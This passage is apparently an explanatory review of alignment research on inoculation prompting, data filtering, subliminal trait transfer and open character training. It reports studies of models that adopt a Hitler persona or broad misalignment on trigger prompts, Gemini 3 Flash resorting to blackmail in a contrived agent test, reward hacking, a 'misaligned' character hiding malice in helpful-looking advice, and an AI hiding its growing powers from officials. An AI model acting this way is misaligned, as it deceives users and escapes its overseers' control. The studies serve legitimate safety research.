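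Inoculation prompts can apparently be more general in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that Anthropic's general prompts worked well, while the fine-tuning experiments needed prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. A developer can write a prompt that specific only if they know how the model will cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers after seeing the prompt, so even a general prompt helps produce any cheating that occurs. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt is added to answers from another source and may fit them badly.

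### When the bad character returns

If inoculation teaches a model to behave badly on request, the same request should still produce bad behaviour after training. Tan and colleagues found that it did, and that prompts about the kind of code the model writes could also bring out broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested how much such a trigger can differ from the original wording and still work. These results are further cases of conditional misalignment.

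They began with the educational control, which researchers had treated as harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for a class gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When a similar classroom framing was added to the questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, even though the framing included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with or without the framing. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

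Next they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. A model that gave misaligned answers under that same prompt would just be following instructions, so the informative tests use harmless prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" both produced misaligned answers, and a prompt encouraging political incorrectness produced more. None of these prompts produced misaligned answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

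The largest reversal involved Adolf Hitler. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that fitted Hitler's life, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Those 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for this format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The rate fell to 1% or less in seven of them, and the method failed in one.

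In the nine models where inoculation had worked, restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate of the Hitler persona to nearly 100%, compared with the original 31%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced a rate of 90% in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back, as could unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original. Broad misalignment followed the same pattern more weakly. Its rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the prompt was restored.

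A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present these results as examples of what can happen, without claiming to know how often it happens in general.

### Training on a model's own answers

These models had learned from answers written by other models or taken from existing datasets. Anthropic's reinforcement learning presumably used on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers. To approximate this with ordinary fine-tuning, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on its own answers and on Qwen3-32B's, using the same instruction as the inoculation prompt.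 They repeated the comparison with other models and with insecure code. The figures below are from tests that included the training prompt or a similar classroom framing.

| Model and task | Misaligned after training on another model's answers | Misaligned after training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
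| GPT-4.1, educational insecure code | 8.0% | 0% |

On-policy data also eliminated GPT-4.1's misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the trivia prompt and under one asking for correct answers. It made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B, but a finer comparison suggests that the source of the answers matters for that model too. Dubiński and colleagues collected false answers from five models and ranked them by how probable they were under the model being trained. After training on the most probable answers, 0.2% of DeepSeek's responses and 2.7% of Qwen's were misaligned under the prompt. After training on the second least probable, the rates were 8.7% and 15.8%. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which training changes the model less if, given the prompt, it would already have written something similar.

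Reasoning may help in a similar way. Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning throughout training, and a line such as "the user wants a wrong answer" gives an innocent explanation for the falsehood that follows. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek on false answers by Qwen, either with Qwen's reasoning or with the reasoning removed. Under the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of answers were misaligned when the training data included the reasoning, and 6.3% when it didn't. They also compare both figures with the 18.4% from the earlier experiment, but some of that larger drop could come from answer length, because the answers in the earlier data had at most eight words and these had at least 20.

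### How much the triggers matter

Inoculation may still be worth using because it reduces misbehaviour in most conversations. Suppose a model calls itself Hitler 1% of the time without the inoculation prompt and 100% of the time with it. Its average rate stays below the original 31% as long as the prompt appears in fewer than about 30% of the conversations that use the trigger format. Developers also know the inoculation prompt and can test variations of it, which is easier than guessing which bad examples are hidden in a large dataset. Dubiński and colleagues accept that the method can help if developers understand its limits.

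But a company that builds a product on someone else's model writes one system prompt and uses it for every customer. "You are a direct, honest assistant" is an ordinary system prompt, and if it triggered the unwanted behaviour, all of that company's users would be exposed. The model's developer can't list every such prompt in advance, especially when a few shared words or an opposite instruction can be enough to trigger the behaviour. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to follow direct requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

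Anthropic's figure of 75% to 90% comes from tests without the training prompt, so it does not show how well inoculation holds up when that prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues expect triggers to be weaker in Anthropic's setting, partly because it uses on-policy data and reasoning, and partly because cheating on a test is less closely tied to evil than adopting a Nazi persona. They did not run reinforcement learning themselves, so this remains a prediction, though fine-tuning results give it some support. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained even with the prompt present.

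### Improved versions

One way to try to keep a fixed sentence from becoming a trigger is to vary it. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the prompt across examples made wanted traits less dependent on it, but often greatly weakened the suppression of unwanted traits. Later methods are meant to avoid this trade-off.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with a removable adapter. They first train this adapter only on the bad behaviour, then attach it with its weights fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad behaviour, the second has less need to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter, and no user can restore it by typing a sentence.

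In three setups where inoculation prompts had created triggers, the researchers found no triggers with the basic adapter, even when they tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or concerned the same subject. Adapters also worked for behaviours that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. A random adapter of the same size had no effect, so the method depends on what the adapter has learned. The basic adapter kept less of the wanted behaviour than an inoculation prompt did. Versions that adjust the adapter's strength as the model reads kept more, but some triggers came back. The average advantage over other methods is uncertain because results varied widely across the nine setups.

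*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inoculation prompt for most of the training data but pairs clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, with many different prompts, including one that directly negates the inoculation prompt. The method assumes that the developer can identify a few clean examples, perhaps 5% of the data, and repeats them until they make up 25% of the training examples. The model therefore sees good behaviour under the kinds of prompt that might otherwise trigger the unwanted behaviour, much as ContextLift pairs harmless examples with sentences from the harmful context.

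Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this variant in six setups, each with its own wanted and unwanted behaviour, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in every setup and, on average, preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. It also led to less emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice. Mislabelling a bad example as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so it is safer to treat doubtful examples as bad.

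The bad behaviour still appeared when a prompt asked for it. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones, the behaviour fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. This works better than diluting the insecure code with ordinary chat because the good answers appear in the same context as the bad ones.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new artificial word to stand for the bad behaviour, use it as the inoculation prompt and remove it before release. This method outperformed other inoculation methods and worked against reward hacking, but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis indicates that the behaviour remains in the model, tied to an input that users can't enter.

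Ordinary words in a prompt can sometimes still bring out the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that teaches a model an artificial word before its main post-training. When asked for synonyms of the word, these models often gave answers such as "quarantine", "sandbox" and "simulation". Using "quarantine" in place of the artificial word in the prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions.

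## Removing training examples to remove a behaviour

Inoculation and data dilution both leave the bad examples in the training data. A developer who can find those examples could instead delete them and retrain the model. In some experiments, deletion hardly changed the behaviour, but in others, deleting a well-chosen fifth of the data changed it noticeably.

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Google DeepMind researchers investigated the failures. They studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it seems to have a large effect on how safely Gemini models behave. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini with only pre-training and SFT scored similarly to the finished models on safety tests.

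### Behaviours that came from the teacher

Developers often fine-tune a model, the student, on answers written by an existing model, the teacher. Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Flash as the student and examined three unwanted behaviours that it shows after its usual fine-tuning. When summarising documents from 2026, it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. In a contrived test where it acts as an agent, it sometimes resorts to blackmail. It also expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

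The open model Olmo 3 did not show these behaviours after its own fine-tuning, although it may have avoided blackmail only because it rarely detected the opportunity. The two models differ in their pre-training, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to them. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, each time with answers from a different source.

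The student still showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Negative emotion fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. An LLM judge flagged 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The researchers replaced the answers to these prompts in some training runs and dropped the prompts in others.

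| The 734 date prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | Absent |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Present |

The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play. In both cases, using a different teacher's answers for 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

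A likely reason is that a replacement answer trains the student in what to do instead. If the prompts are missing, the student's behaviour on them depends on everything else Gemini wrote, and Google DeepMind describes related behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap. Epifano found that correct medical answers repaired a model better than general chat did, which also suggests that developers should correct bad examples rather than delete them.

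Blackmail was especially hard to trace to one source. The researchers think it comes from Gemini's general readiness to play roles. But blackmail also increased when they took a dataset of Olmo answers and added Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts involving refusals. If many parts of the data can each produce a behaviour, the rest can still produce it after one part is deleted.

### Seven possible explanations

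Google DeepMind considered seven reasons why a behaviour might survive filtering. The evidence below concerns date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the behaviour escape the filter | Still possible |
| The remaining answers imply an assistant that has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and copies what pre-training text told it about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three behaviours responded differently |
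| The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the student falls back on pre-training | Unlikely, because changing only the answers changed the behaviour |
| Certain prompts cause the behaviour whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pre-training fixed the behaviour permanently | Unlikely, because Olmo's answers removed it |
| The answers carry hidden traces of the teacher's traits | Unlikely, according to the researchers, because teacher and student had different starting weights |

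Random mixtures of the two sets of answers give mild support to the idea of an implied assistant, which resembles the persona selection model. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, as it might if each answer added a little evidence about the assistant's character, but ordinary generalisation from mild examples could produce the same curve. The researchers did not settle on a cause for negative emotion.

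### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Researchers call the last possibility in the table subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and it is how Clarke and colleagues' models learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

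Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and they gave a mathematical reason. In a simple version, the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the love of cats. For any input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ records how each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

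$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J_x^\top J_x\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along $\delta$, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, this guarantee disappears.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect was strong only for certain adapter sizes and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%.

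Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found a usually much weaker effect between models that differed in starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

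This weakens Google DeepMind's argument, because different starting weights don't rule out subliminal learning. Written answers may also carry traits between models better than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people to meet an operational goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. A student from a different model generation, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided the harmful choice in 31% of test scenarios after learning from the risk-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the risk-avoiding one. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

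Tang and Yen traced part of the signal to the roughly 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from training reduced the difference between the students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. A filter for harmful answers would delete nothing from this data, whereas using a different teacher would change the signal throughout.

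Filtering might itself help pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's outputs, so some prompts disappeared from the data entirely. The researchers suggest that students could pick up the trait from which prompts remain, even if every remaining example is harmless. This is only a conjecture, and the trait also passed to larger students when the filter kept most of the data.

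### Estimating the influence of each example

A developer could avoid judging examples by their appearance and estimate instead how much each one changes the model. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI did this for emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then estimated the influence of each example $m$ with the formula

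$$I_m = -\nabla_\theta\phi^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_m$$

Here $\phi$ measures misalignment, $\ell_m$ is the training loss on the example, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. The part $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell_m$ estimates how the weights would move if the example counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta\phi$ gives the estimated change in misalignment.

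Suppose a model had only two weights, and misalignment rose by 3 per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second. A training example that moves the weights by (0.2, 0.1) has an influence of 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. One that moves them by (0.1, −0.2) has an influence of 3 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.1.

To estimate $\nabla_\theta\phi$, Paulo and colleagues had the misaligned model answer 44 questions ten times each, and a second model scored the answers. They compared each score with the average for the same question, which separates misalignment from features that all the answers share, such as being in English. Calculating $H$ exactly would take too much computation, so they approximated it with EK-FAC. Measuring only whether the two gradients point in similar directions takes less computation and worked almost as well.

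These scores are predictions, so the researchers tested them by deleting examples and training the model again, 12 times for each condition. Without deletion, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice harmful, so the ranking used its confidence in that label.

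| Examples deleted (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Deleting training examples was more effective at strengthening misalignment than at weakening it. The contrast was larger when the researchers trained on only a small selection of examples. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples they chose.

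The most influential examples tended to be confident and plainly wrong. One told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but hardly malicious. However, ranking the examples by influence predicted the results of retraining better than ranking them by wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities. Part of the difference is how well the model learned to give bad advice. It gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time after training on the 20% of examples with the least influence, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

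WildGuard did much better when half the advice was good, ranking a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Deleting examples by influence still left slightly less misalignment than deleting them by WildGuard score, even though it removed fewer bad examples. A harmfulness score can identify bad advice without showing which pieces of it affect the model most.

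Influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. For bad career and education advice, some pairs of models ranked the examples in roughly opposite orders. Two training runs of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Differences between models are plausible because both gradients in the formula depend on the model's current weights. An answer that is improbable under one model, and so changes it a lot, may be close to what another would have written. Scores from other models still helped somewhat, but Paulo and colleagues found no clear tendency for models of the same family to agree more.

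### When deletion works

The studies measured success differently. Influence-based deletion had a real effect, reducing misalignment from 45% to 40%, but by Google DeepMind's standard the behaviour would not count as removed.

The kind of behaviour also affects how well filtering works. Rosser and Lee found this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* by testing similar filters on two problems. In the easier one, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, deleted half the mixture and retrained the model.

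| How they chose what to delete | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The zero for the LLM judge should be treated with some caution. The judge missed 163 bad examples, about 3% of the remaining data, so filtering diluted the bad data but did not eliminate it. The test also used the standard questions, which have no financial cues that might reveal conditional misalignment.

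Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on about 25,000 ordinary assistant examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10% of examples that a filter ranked highest generally worked no better than deleting 10% at random. The model kept saying things like "your feelings are valid", even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording.

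Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour that filters reduced. Training the model only on coding problems also didn't increase refusal, though it produced the other behaviours to some extent. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, which almost any assistant data brings out. Refusal seems to depend on particular examples, which a filter can find. This doesn't explain why filters failed to remove validation of feelings, which the fine-tuning also seemed to teach. The experiment used a lightweight form of fine-tuning, so full training might give different results.

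Filtering has also worked on real data when the target was a harmful behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that a model learned to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training, and that deleting the examples flagged by a probe significantly reduced this. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ranked a public set of assistant conversations by how strongly each one activated an "evil" direction in the model. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on everything, and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 100. The method was about 20 times faster than calculating influence. In artificial datasets, it sometimes missed harmful examples that were wrong answers to mathematics problems, which don't look evil.

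No filter was best in every case. EK-FAC did better than WildGuard at ranking bad advice but barely better than chance on the financial mixture. An LLM judge is well suited to separating bad advice from harmless chat, but less suited to deciding which of two bad answers will do more damage. The two teams also calculated influence differently, which may explain some of the gap.

Before filtering the data, a developer could train the model only on a part unrelated to the behaviour, such as the coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, deleting examples from the rest of the data is unlikely to remove it, and generating new answers with a different teacher model may be more worthwhile.

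## Training a whole character and its side effects on other values

In Google DeepMind's experiments, a student model picked up unwanted habits from its teacher's answers. Character training instils traits in the same way, but deliberately. A developer describes the values and manner an assistant should have, then trains the model until it shows them without instructions in the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both shape their assistants this way, but neither has published the full procedure.

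In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of character training, with code, data and trained models. They trained eleven characters into each of three small assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Baines and colleagues later modified the procedure to make their Big Five adapters. Other researchers have since checked the released models for side effects that the original tests did not cover.

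### From a written description to a trained character

Eight of the characters mostly describe a manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values more directly. The "flourishing" character tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

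Each character begins as a constitution, a manually written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease". The sarcastic one describes an assistant that jokes, exposes nonsense and deflects bad questions. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the wording after testing early models.

The second stage is distillation. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The student answers the same requests without the constitution. If a user asks where to buy steroids, the ordinary Llama replies "I can't help with that", while a sarcastic teacher might decline with a joke. A form of preference training called direct preference optimisation then teaches the student to favour the teacher's answer. For a request $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss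 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_0$ gives them under the original model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the sarcastic answer by 12 and lowers that of the plain one by 8. The bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

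This formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the loss could fall even if both became less probable. Maiya and colleagues therefore added a small term that rewards the chosen answer directly and a penalty for moving far from the original model. They combined a general set of requests with new ones written to bring out each statement in the constitution.

In the third stage, introspection, the student writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, including a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one text, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts then teaches the student details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

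*A list of research directions in character training* gives a theoretical objection to letting a model write this material. A model with a hidden goal might write admirable reasons only to protect that goal, and training on those texts would then reinforce the pretence. Nothing suggests that these small models had hidden goals, but the objection matters more for stronger models.

In two examples, the finished sarcastic Llama's manner has changed far more than its position. It still refuses to help a user find steroids, but suggests that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. When a user claims that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, it calls this "another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research", then points out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people vaccinate.

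### How deep the character goes

A model's description of its own personality is weak evidence of how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits each model adopted when given a choice. A system prompt offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and an LLM judge inferred from the answer which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated a chess-style Elo rating for each trait, which rose each time the judge picked that trait over another.

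Training strengthened the intended traits and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions describe only what the character should be like. Both the loving and the flourishing character became less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing one moved more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, and the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned character became more argumentative and less remorseful.

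Before training, Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards excitable and even anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, which shows that the procedure can overwrite much of a model's starting character. However, the judge was GLM-4.5-Air, which had also been the teacher, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

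In a second test, the researchers checked whether models would keep their character when told to drop it. They trained a classifier, a small model that identifies which of the eleven characters wrote an answer. They then added instructions such as "ignore any role-play and respond naturally". Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained characters were the easiest for the classifier to recognise.

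The introspection stage helped most when the conversation had begun out of character. The original model wrote the first answer, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's labels that are right (precision, $P$) with the share of a character's texts that it finds (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

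| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Some of this gain could come simply from more training, since the fully trained models saw 12,000 additional texts. Maiya and colleagues propose varying the amount and source of the introspective data to test this.

An LLM judge also compared pairs of answers for coherence and rated the trained characters above steered ones 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Steering for sarcasm had made Llama answer the vaccine question in capital letters, with hyphenated strings dozens of words long. The trained characters beat prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which exaggerates prompted characters less.

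### What happened to the models' abilities

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests on three of the characters. Two of the tests are shown here, one on questions that invite common misconceptions and one on broad knowledge. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Llama | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
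| Misconceptions, Qwen | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Misconceptions, Gemma | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Knowledge, Llama | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Knowledge, Qwen | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Knowledge, Gemma | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

They conclude that only the misaligned character caused notable losses, and that these may be intentional, because its constitution calls for misleading advice. This is a fair summary for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen lost about seven points on the misconceptions test under both benevolent characters, several times the standard error of 1.2. Warmth alone can't explain this, since Qwen lost as much with the flourishing character, which is supposed to tell hard truths, as with the loving one. Qwen also gained more than ten points on a test of common-sense reasoning with both characters, so its average hides changes in opposite directions.

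### Scoring every character against every constitution

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) scores Qwen versions of all eleven characters against all eleven constitutions, for 121 combinations. This can show whether training a model to be loving also makes it more sycophantic, for example, which a test of lovingness alone would miss.

The scores come from a method introduced in *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another. One model acts as judge and two others answer the same moral dilemma, usually about an AI choosing between rules and results. The judge reads one constitution, considers how well each answer fits it, then picks a winner or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers, and the answering models aren't shown the constitution. Besides the trained characters, the models included the original Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5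 Pro.

From these choices the researchers estimate a table $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the share of its trust that judge $i$ places in model $j$. Each row adds up to 1. The final scores $t$ satisfy

$$t = tT$$

so a model scores well if judges who themselves score well trust it. With two models, suppose the first splits its trust 0.6 to 0.4 between itself and the second, and the second splits its trust 0.2 to 0.8. A plain average of the two judges would give scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The equation gives 0.33 and 0.67, because the second model also counts for more as a judge. For $N$ models, the researchers convert the scores to an Elo scale:

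$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

On this scale, a gain of 120 points doubles a model's score $t_j$.

In an earlier check with Llama, *EigenBench* ranked six models by how loving they were. The model trained on the loving constitution and the one prompted with it took the top two places, and the original Llama came last, so the method can detect at least this character.

### Which values moved by accident

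Training generally had the intended effect. Relative to the original Qwen, characters gained an average of 156 points on their own constitution. The sycophantic character gained 241, the humorous one 226 and the mathematical one 223. The flourishing character, which the study calls "goodness", gained the least, at 15.

Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. Training for goodness also lowered the loving score. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that the developer's training had already brought Qwen's goodness near its limit, so almost any further change would reduce it.

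The result may be partly due to the constitution's instructions to be directly honest and to take a clear stand instead of a middle view. Under these instructions, a gentle or playful answer could lose points without being any less ethical. The result also shows the limits of the test of trait choices. The loving and flourishing characters had looked broadly alike on that test, so a developer could reasonably expect training for one to help the other, but on these dilemmas it had the opposite effect.

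The sarcastic character had the most worrying side effect: it scored 140 points above the original model on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the character trained to be misaligned. The researchers regard this as a harmful generalisation from an apparently innocent trait. The misaligned character also scored 52 points above the original on sarcasm.

One of their examples makes the score look less alarming. Another AI offers to help an AI traffic manager hide its growing powers from city officials, and the sarcastic model replies "Oh yes!", then mocks the idea of an "autonomous traffic dictator". A person would probably read this as an objection. But the misalignment constitution rewards taking pleasure in people's discomfort and encouraging bad behaviour behind a friendly front, and a judge might find both in the model's mock agreement.

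EigenBench gives more weight to judges that are closer to a constitution, on the assumption that they judge it better, but a model trained to mislead people may not judge anything reliably. The study proposes giving all judges equal weight for constitutions that encourage misleading people.

Two other results suggest that the link goes beyond tone. When the researchers gave the original Qwen the sarcastic constitution as a prompt, the link disappeared, because judges found its irony obviously theatrical. Training had apparently produced a quieter hostility that prompting did not. The researchers also tested versions of the larger Qwen2.5-32B that others had made misaligned by training them on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. These versions scored higher on sarcasm and lower on goodness than the original, although they had not been trained to be sarcastic. Under the persona selection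 model, we would expect this if contempt for the user is evidence of both a sarcastic and a misaligned character.

The study is slightly unclear about which models its main comparison used. The main text refers to the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released, but the appendix describes models from the end of preference training, with different settings. If the appendix is right, the side effects were measured in characters that had not yet gone through introspection. In a separate experiment that followed the loving character through training, most of the gain in lovingness came during preference training, which also lowered goodness. Introspection then raised the loving score to its highest point.

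### Adding a prompt to a trained character

Prompts changed the original Qwen less predictably than training did. They worked well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, but the mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points, whereas training raised it by 223. The loving prompt had little effect on Qwen, although a similar prompt had worked on Llama. *Side Effects of Character Training* describes the side effects of prompting as somewhat stronger overall than those of training, though goodness was a clear exception.

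Prompting the model to be misaligned even raised the goodness score. When the prompted model had to decide whether to use an algorithm trained on data collected without consent, it recommended working with the original researchers to obtain consent. Its earlier safety training had apparently led it to resist the prompt, and the judges credited it for this.

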